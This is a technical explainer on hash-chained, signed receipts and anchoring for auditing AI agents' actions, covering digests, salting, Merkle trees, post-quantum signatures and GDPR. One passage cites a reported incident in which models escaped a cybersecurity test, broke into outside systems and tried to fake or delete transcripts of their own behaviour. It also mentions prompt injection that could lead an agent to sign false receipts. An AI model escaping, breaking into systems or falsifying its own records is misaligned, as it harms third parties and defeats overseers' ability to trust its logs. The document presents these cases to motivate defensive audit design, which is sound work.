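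The address also depends on the software that produces the bytes. In *EIO-Agents* (2026), a format for records of agent evaluations, a new schema version or a change in the conversion code's output gives a new digest. Deriving a record again requires the library version listed in its header.

### Storing once and referring by digest

Storing the body of a repeated decision only once saves little, because the four-field body is 71 bytes long, the same length as its digest with the `sha256:` prefix. The larger savings come from policies and long messages that thousands of receipts share.

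The savings also depend on the database. *Pollard* (Syed and Silaghi, 2026) describes a library that records an agent's steps as a tree. In tests with a lot of repeated content, storing that content once reduced the space per step to 25% on SQLite, but only to 96% on PostgreSQL.

A record can also refer to another by its digest. The refund decision, for example, uses H3 to refer to the policy and H4 to refer to the complaint. The payment record should refer to the event record, because H7 covers both approvals and doesn't show which one led to the payment.

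*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) uses such references to assign responsibility when groups of AI agents and robots cause harm. Each message cites the digests of the messages it acts on. If a cited message is missing from the record, the auditor can see the gap and treats it as uncertainty. The citation also shows which message came first, because nobody can cite the digest of a message that doesn't exist yet.

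### Recognising a retry

The fields in a hashed record determine which actions count as the same. *ZeroGate* (2026), an agent runtime, computes a payload digest from the payload bytes and an action digest from an object that also includes the operation and destination. If the shop sent identical refund instructions to two payment services, the payload digests would match but the action digests would differ.

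Hopley's payment draft gives each payment an `action_ref`, which stays the same throughout, and a `transition_hash` for each stage. The second digest covers five fields: the `action_ref`, the state, the time of the transition, the time when someone verified the agent's authority, and the time of the last check that nobody had revoked it. The published test vectors share this `action_ref`:

```
7528529a8be2044488e603b7913efaa4f83620dbcc63010d4a1478cf7e9a473c
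```

Each state has its own times and its own `transition_hash`:

| State | `transition_hash` |
|---|---|
| PENDING | `0957638b64c790292c11d90e9ae15576a6454f37f23a0aade222acf9e2ea18b0` |
| COMMITTED | `f49faa7c4f82bd842705374311f5f6af073826539d519d0b65de3263258eac5f` |
| REVERSED | `681a6026dbbac7555c46282eaf617d3f02560925ed8b44c31e3c854fcfc1f613` |

If the connection drops and the software resends the COMMITTED transition with the same five values, it gets the digest beginning `f49f` again, so the payment service can recognise the repeat. To get the same digest, the software has to save the original times and reuse them.

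The retry rule conflicts with security. Before retrying a payment, a careful service would check again that nobody had revoked the agent's authority, but recording the time of the new check changes the `transition_hash`. The service could instead look for an earlier record with the same `action_ref` and state. Hopley also acknowledges that the retry rule doesn't control access, because an attacker who controls the inputs can change a timestamp and get a new digest.

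Pollard includes an action's history in its identifier:

```
identifier = H(marker || canonical(parent, kind, attempt, input))
```

H is the hash function, `||` joins two sequences of bytes, and the marker is a fixed value for step identifiers. The parent is the identifier of the previous step, which was itself computed from its own parent, and so on back to the first step. If the agent had read a different complaint before requesting the refund, the refund step would have a different identifier even with the same input.

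The identifiers behave differently for a retry and for the customer who returns two lamps at the same price, a week apart:

| Identifier | Retry of one refund | Second lamp's refund |
|---|---|---|
| Digest of the decision body without a return number | same | same |
| Digest of the decision body with a return number | same | different |
| Hopley's `action_ref` | same if the software reuses the saved time | different |
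| Pollard's step identifier | same if the parent and attempt number stay the same | different if it follows a different step |

Syed and Silaghi compared the identifiers in their system, Pollard, with a cache that matched steps only by their arguments. The cache produced 930 unsafe matches between steps with different histories, while Pollard produced none. However, a payment service or second policy engine can't compute a refund's identifier without also having the parent step's identifier.

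Pollard doesn't guarantee that a refund happens only once either. If the payment service pays but the database fails before Pollard saves the result, Syed and Silaghi leave it to the application to decide whether repeating the payment is safe.

### How likely two receipts are to share an address

A set of n different records contains about n²/2 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 2^256 chance of sharing a digest. The probability of at least one accidental collision is therefore about n²/2^257. For 2^40 receipts (about 1.1 trillion), this is 2^80/2^257 = 2^−177, or about 1 in 2 × 10^53. A business writing a million receipts a day would take about 3,000 years to reach that number.

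This assumes the full 256 bits. Older versions of Farley's software cut policy digests to 16 hexadecimal characters, or 64 bits. Accidental collisions would still be rare in a small archive, but a dishonest shop could search for two policies with the same short digest. The search would take around 2^32 attempts, or about seven minutes at ten million attempts per second. Farley now tells verifiers not to treat these short values as recomputable.

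### Algorithm prefixes and record types

The prefix `sha256:` identifies the hash function. The digest's length isn't enough to identify it, because other functions, such as SHA3-256, also produce 64 hexadecimal characters. Farley requires verifiers to reject a previous-receipt digest with an unfamiliar prefix instead of assuming SHA-256. The verifier also needs its own list of acceptable functions. Otherwise, an attacker could label a digest `md5:` to make the verifier use MD5, an old function for which collisions are easy to create.

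When one record contains another's digest, adding or removing the digest's prefix changes the containing record's bytes. Hopley requires the prefix on receipt digests but forbids it on `action_ref` and `transition_hash`. Etcheverry and Ives omit the prefix and name the hash function in a separate field, `hash_algo`.

The prefix doesn't identify the type of record. A refund estimate and an approval with the same three fields and values would have the same address, so someone could present a reference to one as a reference to the other. Different DSSE payload types would give the two records different signatures, but a digest of the record alone doesn't include the payload type.

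*Domain separation* solves this by including the record type in the hashed bytes. The refund decision uses its `schema` field for this purpose. *Actions with Receipts* hashes an object with a `domain` field next to the events and schema version, and Pollard uses different markers for step identifiers, results and the seal over a whole tree.

Hopley's records have no such field and mostly rely on different field names. This doesn't work for policies, because the draft accepts any JSON object as a policy document. Someone could take the four-field object that links a payment to an action and present it as a policy, and its policy digest would equal its payment digest.

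### Building the policy digest

A policy often consists of several files, and the receipt needs one digest for all of them. Suppose the shop keeps its amount limit and return period in two files written in Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services. Under Farley's rules, it hashes the exact bytes of each file and lists the results in a *manifest*:

```
{"construction":"acta-policy-digest-v1","engine":"cedar","files":[{"name":"amount.cedar","sha256":"H12"},{"name":"period.cedar","sha256":"H13"}]}
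```

The digest of the manifest's canonical bytes is H3, the policy digest in the receipt. Changing or renaming a file changes H3. So does converting the files' line endings, even though the rules stay the same.

Farley forbids the simpler method of joining the files and hashing the result once, because the boundaries between files disappear. The files `["ab","c"]` and `["a","bc"]` both become `abc`. If the shop's files contained only the numbers 100 (the limit in euros) and 14 (the return period in days), they would become `10014`, and so would a limit of 1,001 euros with a return period of 4 days. A separator doesn't reliably solve this, because a file may contain the separator. The manifest lists each file with its own name and digest, so the boundaries are clear.

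For a policy written as a JSON object, Hopley hashes the canonical JSON directly. The draft's first example policy limits transfers to 1,000 and blocks one jurisdiction, while the second raises the limit to 100,000 and blocks none. Their published digests are:

```
sha256:acc943b05fa8e8096e5b313288bc4f919cc2661f167c833770509a53049afa1c
sha256:858fd6694716f503448ea89da802c0c2942e2619938f126d0088cb4ba9af5d35
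```

An auditor needs both the policy files and the recipe to check H3. Without a published recipe, the auditor can't tell whether H3 covers the files, their names or neither. During the dispute, the shop could choose a recipe that makes a stricter policy produce H3, for example by adding a suitable constant to the real hash. Farley calls such a digest an "opaque label". An auditor can use it to tell that two receipts have the same label, but not which rules applied. Issuers who want outsiders to check their policies should publish the files and the recipe together, at a web address that contains the digest.

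### Guessing what a digest hides

A digest hides its input only if the input is hard to guess. A refund amount from 0.00 to 1,000.00 euros has 100,001 possible values, so anyone who has a bare SHA-256 digest of the amount can hash all of them in under a second and find that 49.90 matches.

Hashing the whole decision body doesn't help much. If order numbers run from A-0000 to A-9999, an approved refund in euros has about a billion possible combinations of order number and amount. An attacker who knows the format can try them all in about 100 seconds at ten million attempts per second.

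Hopley describes one such digest as "No-PII", meaning it contains no personally identifiable information. The digest covers only the payer's account address and the network, with no secret value, so anyone can collect the addresses on a public blockchain, hash each one and look for a match.

*Notarized Agents* (2026) also uses plain digests of an action's input and output, but encrypts the receipt that contains them so that only the agent's owner can read it, which keeps outsiders from testing guesses against the digests. The digests are meant to limit what the owner can reconstruct, but the owner could still work out something as predictable as a refund amount.

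### Salting and disclosing single fields

In Farley's commitment mode, each field has its own salt, because a shared one would let anyone who received it with one field guess the others. The shop then combines the fields in a *Merkle tree*, in which each digest above the bottom row covers the two below it. For the refund, with R1 to R4 as salts and L1 to L4 as the fields' digests, the calculation is:

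```
L1 = SHA-256(00 || {"name":"amount","salt":"R1","value":"49.90"})
L2 = SHA-256(00 || {"name":"currency","salt":"R2","value":"EUR"})
L3 = SHA-256(00 || {"name":"decision","salt":"R3","value":"allow"})
L4 = SHA-256(00 || {"name":"order","salt":"R4","value":"A-1017"})
N1 = SHA-256(01 || L1 || L2)
N2 = SHA-256(01 || L3 || L4)
root = SHA-256(01 || N1 || N2)
```

The signed receipt contains the root. To show an accountant only the amount, the shop sends the field's name, value (49.90) and position, the number of fields, and R1, L2 and N2. The accountant computes L1, N1 and the root, then compares the root with the one in the receipt. The order number stays hidden, although the accountant learns that there are three other fields.

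The field's name is part of the hashed data so that the shop can't present a delivery fee of 49.90 as the refund amount. The bytes `00` and `01` are another example of domain separation, and prevent anyone from presenting a pair of digests inside the tree as a field.

Salts don't help if the receipt reveals the same information elsewhere. Farley allows a receipt to keep fields in plain text beside their commitments. The optional digest of the tool's input is unsalted and comes with the input's size, which is 52 bytes for the refund. Anyone who knew the format and the order number could work out from the size that the amount was between 10.00 and 99.99 euros, which leaves only 9,000 amounts to try against the digest.

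### Keeping equal digests equal

If the salt changes each time, the harness can't match the refund with its retry. *Secret-keyed hashing* avoids this problem. An *HMAC* (hash-based message authentication code) combines the record with a secret key, so equal records have equal digests under the same key, but outsiders can't test guesses without the key. The shop's harness and policy engines can share the key and still recognise retries. A customer can't check a digest without the key, and giving it out would let the customer test guesses about every other record hashed with it.

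| | Plain SHA-256 | Random salt for each field | HMAC with a shared key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do equal decisions have equal digests? | yes | no | yes, under the same key |
| Can an outsider test guesses? | yes | only with the salt | only with the key |
| Can the shop prove one field without exposing others? | only if it hashes fields separately and the others are hard to guess | yes | no, because the proof reveals the key |

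The shop could use both an HMAC to recognise retries internally and salted commitments in receipts for outsiders. If the HMAC values also leave the company, outsiders can't read the decisions but can still see which ones are equal.

### Deleting data without breaking the chain

If a customer asks the shop to delete the refund data, removing the whole receipt would leave a gap in the chain. With salted commitments, the shop can delete the values and salts and keep the root. The chain still verifies, and nobody can feasibly test guesses against the root, because each salt has at least 128 random bits. Deleting them doesn't remove copies the shop has already sent to an accountant or saved in a backup.

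Farley also allows the shop to derive all of a customer's salts from one secret, so that deleting the secret removes the means of recreating them. Each customer needs a separate secret so that deleting one doesn't affect anyone else's records. Farley's simpler, recommended default is a new random salt for every field in every receipt.

Destroying keys can similarly make encrypted records unreadable, but only if nobody can create the keys again. Agent Flight Recorder derives a key for each batch of events from a master secret, and a key for each event from the batch key. This is convenient for disclosure, although anyone who obtains a batch key can read every event in the batch. It is poorly suited to deletion, because if the shop destroys the refund's key but keeps the master secret, it can derive the same key again. The shop therefore has to delete the encrypted content itself. The log also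 keeps a digest of the unencrypted content, so if the content is predictable, someone could still test guesses against the digest.

### What data protection law accepts

The shop can link order number A-1017 to a customer, so the refund record is personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances. Whether destroying salts or keys satisfies that right is legally unsettled.

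The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, strongly discourages storing personal data as plain text on a blockchain in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). It describes encryption, HMACs and commitments as ways to reduce the risks, but not as full guarantees. Parts of the guidelines don't apply to a chain that one organisation creates and controls for itself, such as the shop's, though the EDPB says the protective measures could still be useful.

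According to the news site PPC Land, a hash without a salt or key is generally insufficient for a public blockchain under the guidelines, and even a salted or keyed hash counts as personal data. That contradicts Hopley's "No-PII" label. Destroying an encryption key makes the data unintelligible only until someone breaks the algorithm. The guidelines are more favourable to commitments that hide their content perfectly, once the organisation has deleted the original and the secret value that opens the commitment. Salted SHA-256 doesn't hide its content perfectly, because someone with unlimited computing power could try every salt.

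During the consultation, the German digital industry association Bitkom (2025) asked whether encrypting data and then destroying the key counts as effective deletion. The law firm Slaughter and May criticises the final text for not giving more guidance on when encryption or hashing might make data anonymous.

Whether a digest is personal data may also depend on who holds it. PPC Land reports that on 4 September 2025, in *EDPS v Single Resolution Board*, the EU's Court of Justice assessed from the recipient's perspective whether information was personal data. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) follow the same approach. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on the information and means each is reasonably likely to use. A salted root might therefore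 be personal data for the shop, which has the order database, but anonymous for an auditor who has neither the salts nor the orders.

These guidelines were open for consultation until 30 October 2026 (Inside Privacy, 2026), so the final version may differ. For now, the shop would be safest treating every digest of a customer's record as personal data and not putting copies where it can't delete them.

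## Signatures, hash chains and outside anchors

Anyone who can edit a record can also replace a digest stored next to it. A signature stops an intruder without the key from forging a record, but it doesn't stop the organization that holds the key.

### What the signature covers

A signature protects only the bytes that were signed, and a receipt often contains others. In the newer kind of Acta receipt, the signature covers the payload but not the two fields that identify the algorithm and the key. Verification fails if someone alters either field, but Farley warns verifiers not to treat these fields as statements by the signer. In Sahu's format, the signature covers up to seven listed fields, and verifiers ignore any others. If the shop put the amount in a field outside that list, anyone could change 49.90 to 4.90 and the signature would still be valid. The amount has to go into `params`,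 which is on the list.

The verifier also needs the right public key. Sahu's receipts contain one, so a program can check the signature immediately. But a forger can create a new key pair, write a receipt that denies the refund, sign it and enclose the matching public key. The signature is then valid but proves nothing. Farley considers this worse than no signature because it gives false assurance, and forbids verifiers to accept a key from inside a receipt unless a trusted outside source confirms it. Farley added this rule after a public test of an earlier draft exposed the gap.

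An auditor could download the key from the shop's website over an authenticated connection or save a copy when the audit contract begins. In a dispute with the shop, the saved copy is better evidence because the shop can replace the key on its website.

### Why the agent should not hold the key

If the agent could sign receipts, a hidden instruction in a customer's message might be enough to make it sign one for a refund that never happened. Agents have already tried to tamper with records of their own behaviour. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) summarises an investigation by METR and Redwood Research into an incident in which OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. The investigators documented attempts to fake, edit or delete transcripts, and a few successful demonstrations of faked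 tool calls. With a signing key, the agents could have given such fakes valid signatures.

The signing key should be in a separate process, or on separate hardware, that the agent can't control. The signer also has to observe the tool call directly. If it signs whatever record the harness sends, a compromised harness can get false records signed without access to the key.

In Audita, a system for assigning responsibility among agents and robots, every agent signs its own messages. Du and Chen want to establish which agent gave a command, so a malicious command with a valid signature is useful evidence against its sender. Their guarantees assume that nobody steals a key.

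If someone steals the shop's key, every receipt signed with it becomes suspect. Farley recommends publishing each key's start and end dates, but the thief can write an earlier date into a forged receipt. To separate old receipts from forgeries, a verifier needs evidence from outside the shop that the old ones existed before the theft.

### Signatures that have to last for years

Farley and Sahu both require implementations to support Ed25519, a signature algorithm based on elliptic curves. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could work out the private key from the public one and sign new receipts with old dates. A valid signature on a receipt dated 2026 would then no longer show that the shop had written it.

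*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) describes how the US standards agency NIST plans to replace such algorithms. The final version deprecates elliptic-curve cryptography at all approved key sizes after 2030, according to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026).

For new systems, Farley recommends ML-DSA-65, a signature algorithm from NIST's post-quantum standards. Its security depends on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Its signatures are 3,309 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519. A chain may contain receipts signed with either algorithm, so the shop can switch without starting a new log.

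On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that attacks some problems on the kind of structured lattice ML-DSA uses. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, assessed it the same day. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that as each component of the lattice gets larger, the attack's running time grows much more slowly than cryptographers had expected. But ML-DSA keeps its components at a fixed size and adds more of them for higher security. At the sizes in the standard, the new attack needs far more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already impractical. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version, ML-DSA-44.

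The panel expects others to improve the attack and doesn't know whether the improvements will threaten the standard. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, using the highest security level that an application can support, and combining algorithms based on different mathematics. For ML-DSA, the highest level is ML-DSA-87, one step above Farley's choice. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that on 3 December NIST reaffirmed its confidence in its post-quantum standards and promised a faster timetable for retiring the older algorithms, but gave no new dates.

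Two days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that unreleased models at both companies had also found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. The companies said the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and aren't an immediate threat to the public. They didn't name the affected algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether Ed25519 is among them. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, which is a good reason not to start a ten-year archive with Ed25519 alone.

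Sahu's format allows a second signature beside the Ed25519 one, over the same bytes. A forger would then have to break both algorithms if the verifier requires both signatures, but could otherwise leave the second one out. The second algorithm doesn't have to be lattice-based. According to Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track*, the attack doesn't affect SLH-DSA, a signature scheme built from hash functions.

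Hash functions resist known quantum attacks better than elliptic curves do. Farley estimates that a quantum computer would cut the work of finding an input for a given SHA-256 digest from 2^256 steps to 2^128, which is still infeasible. The shop can therefore protect its old receipts without signing each one again if it links them by their digests and has an outside party record the last digest before anyone can forge Ed25519 signatures.

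### Four records in a chain

Suppose the policy allowed the refund, the payment service rejected it, and the agent told the customer that the money was on its way. With the signatures and most fields left out, the shop's log contains four records:

```
{"event":"order A-1017 read","seq":1}
{"event":"refund of 49.90 allowed","previous":"H14","seq":2}
{"event":"payment rejected","previous":"H15","seq":3}
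{"event":"customer told refund sent","previous":"H16","seq":4}
```

H14 is the digest of record 1, H15 of record 2, H16 of record 3 and H17 of record 4. In general:

```
previous(i) = SHA-256(record(i-1))
```

Because each record contains the digest of the one before it, H17 depends on all four. A verifier starts at the top, hashes each record and compares the result with the `previous` field of the next:

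| Change to the log | What the verifier finds |
|---|---|
| Someone changes "allowed" to "denied" in record 2 | Record 2 now has the digest H18, but record 3 still contains H15 |
| Someone deletes record 3 | Record 4 contains H16, but the record before it has the digest H15 |
| Someone swaps records 2 and 3 | All three links are wrong |
| Someone deletes records 3 and 4 | Nothing is wrong |

Sahu's published test vectors include a real example with two records. The first has this digest, which the second contains as its link:

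```
18a2a79ac5e4dcc31172783a0f33efc1518d426c5cf0ccd24982d41c9aa3ee4c
```

Changing the user's name in the first record from "alice" to "mallory" makes its signature invalid and breaks the link in the second record.

The last row of the table shows *truncation*. The two remaining records are genuine, their link matches, and their sequence numbers run from 1 to 2 without a gap. The records of the failed payment and the false message to the customer are missing. Farley points out that the record an operator most wants to hide is usually a recent one, and forbids verifiers from calling a chain complete when they have checked only its links and signatures.

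If the customer kept record 4, the shop couldn't pass off the shorter log as complete, because record 4 contains H16, which shows that a third record existed. Without such a copy, a verifier needs a statement of how many records there were. Sahu suggests a signed *head assertion* with the chain's identity, the number of records and the last digest. This assertion has to be stored where the shop can't change it, or the shop can delete it along with the records.

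The shop can also rewrite the middle of the log if it has the signing key. It changes record 2, puts the new digest into record 3, signs record 3 again, and continues to the end. After three months there may be thousands of later records, but a computer can sign them all in seconds. The forgery fails only if someone else has kept one of the original later records or its digest.

### What the link should hash

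The next record can link to the previous record's payload alone or to the whole signed record. Acta uses the whole receipt:

```
previousReceiptHash = "sha256:" + hex(SHA-256(JCS(signed receipt)))
```

If the shop replaces its key and signs an old receipt again, the payload stays the same but the signature changes, so the next link no longer matches. The replacement would go unnoticed if the link covered only the payload. The link also protects the fields identifying the algorithm and the key, which the signature doesn't cover.

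Sahu hashes the exact bytes of the previous line in the log file, again including the signature. A verifier can check these links without a canonicaliser, and the links protect the extra fields that the signature doesn't cover. However, reformatting the file would break every link, which wouldn't happen in Acta's format.

A chain also needs a single writer. If two of the shop's servers both add a record after record 4, both new records contain H17, and the chain splits into two branches even if both servers are honest. Sahu recommends a separate log for each signer. Agent Flight Recorder instead sends simultaneous tool calls through one writer and marks them as a group, so that an investigator doesn't mistake the order in the log for cause and effect.

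### Proving one receipt among a million

To check the refund receipt against the last digest of a long chain, the customer needs every later record, and most of those concern other customers. For a receipt in the middle of a million-record chain, that means half a million records, or about 256 megabytes at 512 bytes each.

A Merkle tree, which Acta uses for the fields of a single receipt, can also cover many receipts. The digests of the four records form the bottom row. Leaving out the bytes that separate the levels, the shop calculates:

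```
N3 = SHA-256(H14 || H15)
N4 = SHA-256(H16 || H17)
root = SHA-256(N3 || N4)
```

To prove that record 2 is in the tree, the shop gives the customer the record, its position, H14 and N4. The customer computes H15, N3 and the root, then compares the root with one from a trusted source. This is an *inclusion proof*. The customer doesn't see the contents of the other three records.

Each level added to the tree doubles the number of receipts it can hold and adds one digest to the proof. A tree with 20 levels above the bottom row can hold 2^20, or 1,048,576, receipts. With a million receipts, a proof therefore needs about 20 digests of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

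Software that builds hash trees needs a rule for when the number of leaves isn't a power of two. Agent Flight Recorder repeats the last digest, so records A, B and C produce the same root as A, B, C and C. The repeated sequence number would reveal the extra record, but storing the number of records with the root is safer. Acta's rule for fields avoids the ambiguity by splitting an incomplete tree unevenly instead of padding it.

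Bindschaedler and colleagues combine both structures. Their recorder chains individual events, then groups them into *epochs*, which contain 100 events in the main tests, and builds a tree for each epoch. It combines the tree's root M with the previous epoch's result R:

```
R(t) = SHA-256(M(t) || R(t-1))
```

The first epoch uses 32 zero bytes in place of an earlier result. If someone deletes a whole epoch, the next epoch's R no longer matches. Only R and a pointer to its predecessor have to leave the company, however many events the epoch contains.

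### Where to put the anchor

An anchor fixes the state of the log at one point. If the anchor contains the number 4 and the digest H17, a verifier hashes the fourth record in today's log. If there is no fourth record, someone has truncated the log, and if the record's digest isn't H17, someone has rewritten the log.

As Brömme explains, an anchor proves that a digest existed no later than the time of anchoring. It doesn't prove when the shop wrote the record or whether its contents are true. Records written since the last anchor are unprotected, so Brömme suggests anchoring important events immediately and routine ones in batches. The shop might anchor a refund of 4,990 euros at once and leave one of 49.90 for the hourly batch.

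| Place for the anchor | Whom the customer has to trust |
|---|---|
| The shop's own database | The shop |
| Write-once storage | The storage provider, and the shop to show the right object |
| Timestamp authority | The authority's clock and signing key |
| Transparency log | The log's operator, or the people who monitor it |
| Public blockchain | The network to stay available and not reverse confirmed entries |
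| Witness | The witness to keep its copy and not cooperate with the shop |

*Write-once storage* prevents a file from being changed or deleted before a fixed date. *Audit & guarantee tiers*, the documentation for agora, a tool that records agent runs, describes storing the signed root in Amazon's S3 service for ten years by default, in a mode where even the account's owner can't remove it. It calls the log only "tamper-detecting" when the root is in the same database, because anyone who can rewrite one can rewrite the other. But the ten-year copy is still in the operator's own account, so a customer needs the shop to grant access and has to know that the shop isn't keeping another root elsewhere.

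A *timestamp authority* signs a digest together with the current time. This prevents the shop from creating a record in December and claiming it dates from September. But the authority receives only digests, so the shop could get timestamps for two contradictory logs on the same day and later present whichever suits it.

A *transparency log* is a public list designed so that operators can add entries but not remove them. It uses a Merkle tree to prove that an entry is included, and monitors can check that each new version still contains the old one. Farley describes a prototype that submits Acta receipts to Rekor, a log run by the open-source project Sigstore. Rekor returns an inclusion proof and a signed time, which makes backdating harder.

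A *public blockchain* spreads the same role across a network of computers. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that it suits companies that haven't agreed on a neutral party before a dispute. They consider write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and think a timestamp authority or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler for companies that have already agreed on an auditor. The customer still has to know which blockchain account belongs to the shop and get the receipt and its proof from the shop.

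The simplest option is a *witness* outside the operator's control, which periodically stores the number of records and the latest digest without seeing any contents. A witness that the shop runs itself gives the customer no extra assurance. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes Brian Kuan's Python package for writing hash-chained logs. Kuan plans to fund the project by selling a hosted witness service, but an auditor or trade association could store the same two values.

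### Two histories for one log

Anchors also help against *equivocation*. Suppose the shop keeps two versions of its log, both starting with record 1. Record 2 allows the refund in the customer's version and denies it in the auditor's. The shop signs both versions, and every link in each is correct, so neither the customer nor the auditor can find anything wrong alone.

If they compare their copies, they find two records with the same sequence number, the same previous digest and valid signatures from the same key, but opposite decisions. The pair is strong evidence against the shop, since nobody without the key could have produced it. If both copies have the same length, comparing only the latest digests is enough to detect the difference and keeps the other records private.

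Customers and auditors rarely meet, so an anchor that both can see is more practical, because only one of the two versions can match it. In Audita, the machine vendor, factory operator, insurer and regulator all hold the same root for each epoch. Acta has no such mechanism, and Farley leaves the problem to a log that outside witnesses check.

The two verifiers must also check the same anchor. If the shop gave the customer one blockchain account and the auditor another, both versions would pass. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore require the operator to publish its account and the address of the anchoring program in advance. If the account anchors two different roots for one epoch, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct.

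### How well Agent Flight Recorder detects tampering

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested how much each of these layers contributes. They compared five configurations, each adding one layer to the one before. They edited, deleted or reordered events at ten positions in a synthetic log of 10,000, including the last two, and created forks by recording a second branch:

| Configuration | What it adds | Edits and deletions caught | Reordering caught | Forks caught |
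|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | plain JSON log | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Schema | fixed fields in CBOR | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Chain | digest of the previous event | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Merkle | a tree for every 100 events | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Full | anchor on a blockchain | 100% | 100% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. The chain missed the change at one position in ten, the final event, because no later event contained its digest. The Merkle configuration detected that change by comparing the event with the digest stored when the epoch closed.

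These rates apply to an attacker who changes an event but no other evidence. An attacker who could also replace the later links and the stored tree would get past the Merkle configuration, because the operator controls everything in it. The final event was also in a completed epoch, but in a log of 10,050 events, the last 50 would not yet have a tree. According to the paper, detecting truncation after an attacker takes over the machine requires a copy of the log elsewhere.

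The full configuration took a median of 47.6 microseconds per event, about 27 more than the plain JSON log's 20.3. The paper's summary mistakenly gives the total, about 48 microseconds, as the added time. Closing an epoch takes longer, so roughly one event in a hundred needed about 30 milliseconds, mostly to build and sign the blockchain transaction. A production system could do that in the background. In a replay of 38 real events from five runs of the coding agent SWE-agent, the full configuration added about 14 microseconds to a median of 2.4.

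### What anchoring costs

To estimate the cost, the researchers sent 100 anchors to Base Sepolia, a test network. Each used an average of 91,800 units of *gas*, the measure of computation for which Ethereum and related networks charge. With 100 events per epoch, 100,000 events need 1,000 anchors. At their assumed prices of 30 billionths of an ether per unit and $2,500 per ether, the cost on Ethereum itself is:

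```
1,000 × 91,800 × 0.00000003 × $2,500 = $6,885
```

The same anchors would cost $2.30 at the much lower gas price assumed for a *layer-2* network, which processes transactions separately and records the results on Ethereum in batches.

Larger epochs cost less but leave more events unprotected at any moment. The times below assume one event per second:

| Events per epoch | Longest wait for an anchor | Ethereum | Layer-2 network |
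|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $688.50 | $0.23 |

A small shop may record only 200 events a day. With 100 events per epoch, it would anchor its log about twice a day and could rewrite the record of a refund for up to half a day before it was anchored. Closing an epoch every few minutes, even if it is nearly empty, would be safer and would be affordable on a layer-2 network.

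The dollar amounts are projections, and gas prices change. The researchers didn't test their system against timestamp authorities or signed digests, so the results don't show that a blockchain works better than either. They ran the detection tests only once, on synthetic data.

They also list limits that a better test wouldn't remove. The recorder can't register actions that bypass it or messages that agents exchange elsewhere. Once an attacker controls the machine, new entries may be false when they are written. During a blockchain outage, the agent keeps working, so the unprotected part of the log grows. A dishonest operator can do the same by delaying an anchor, so someone outside the company has to watch for late anchors.

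## How a verifier checks and replays a receipt

Suppose the customer takes the dispute over order A-1017 to an auditor in December. The shop hands over its log, the decision body and the policy files. The auditor then works through eight steps:

| Step | What a failure means |
|---|---|
| 1. Get the shop's public key from a source other than the receipt | The auditor can't tell who signed the receipt, which may still be genuine |
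| 2. Parse the receipt strictly | The receipt is malformed or ambiguous, so the auditor can't rely on any field |
| 3. Check the format's version and the type of receipt | The auditor needs different software; this isn't evidence of tampering |
| 4. Rebuild the canonical bytes and recompute the digests | Someone changed a record, the shop supplied the wrong one, or two programs canonicalise differently |
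| 5. Verify the signature | The signed bytes have changed, or a different key signed them |
| 6. Check the chain and compare it with an anchor | Someone edited, removed or rewrote records |
| 7. Fetch the policy by its digest | The auditor can't tell which rules applied, although the signature is still valid |
| 8. Evaluate the decision again from the recorded inputs | The policy engine made a mistake, the record lacks an input, or the shop recorded a false decision |

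Verification software should report these failures separately. If it prints "invalid" for both a forged signature and an unfamiliar version number, an honest shop that has just updated its software looks like a forger.

To help the auditor find the right key in step 1, a receipt usually contains a short identifier. Farley recommends using the first 12 characters of the encoded public key. The auditor should still compare the whole key with a trusted copy. The signed payload repeats the identifier as `issuer_id`, and the two values must match.

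For step 3, Sirkkavaara changes the Vaara format's version number only when the set of signed fields, the canonicalisation or the signature method changes. An older verifier can therefore still check a receipt with a new optional field. A verifier also has to identify whether the receipt records a decision or an execution, because the two types have different signed fields.

The signature algorithm affects who can do step 5. Vaara allows HS256, which uses one shared secret for both signing and checking. If the shop gave that secret to the customer, the customer could verify the refund receipt but could also forge one for 499 euros. For a receipt to be useful in a dispute between them, the shop needs to sign it with one of the format's public-key algorithms.

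### Recomputing the decision

Sirkkavaara designed Vaara so that outsiders can recompute a decision instead of trusting the word "allow". The signed part of a decision receipt contains the digest and locator of a separate *evidence record*, which describes what the decision was based on. Several records may share a locator, for example when one action pays several people, so the auditor must hash whatever the locator returns and compare the result with the digest in the receipt.

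In the smallest version of the format, the evidence record identifies the action by a digest called `intent_ref`, which covers the agent, the type of action, its scope and a hash of the arguments, but not the time. The verifier compares this digest with the `intent_ref` of the action that the shop approved. If they differ, the verdict is "deny". If they match but the expected state after the action has changed, the verdict is "revise". If two outcomes have the same attempt identifier, the second is a duplicate and the verdict is "deny".

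If the shop approved 49.90 euros and the agent then requested 499, the arguments would have a different hash and the auditor would get "deny". A receipt containing "allow" would then contradict its own evidence. But this comparison only checks the request against an earlier approval and doesn't apply the shop's refund rules.

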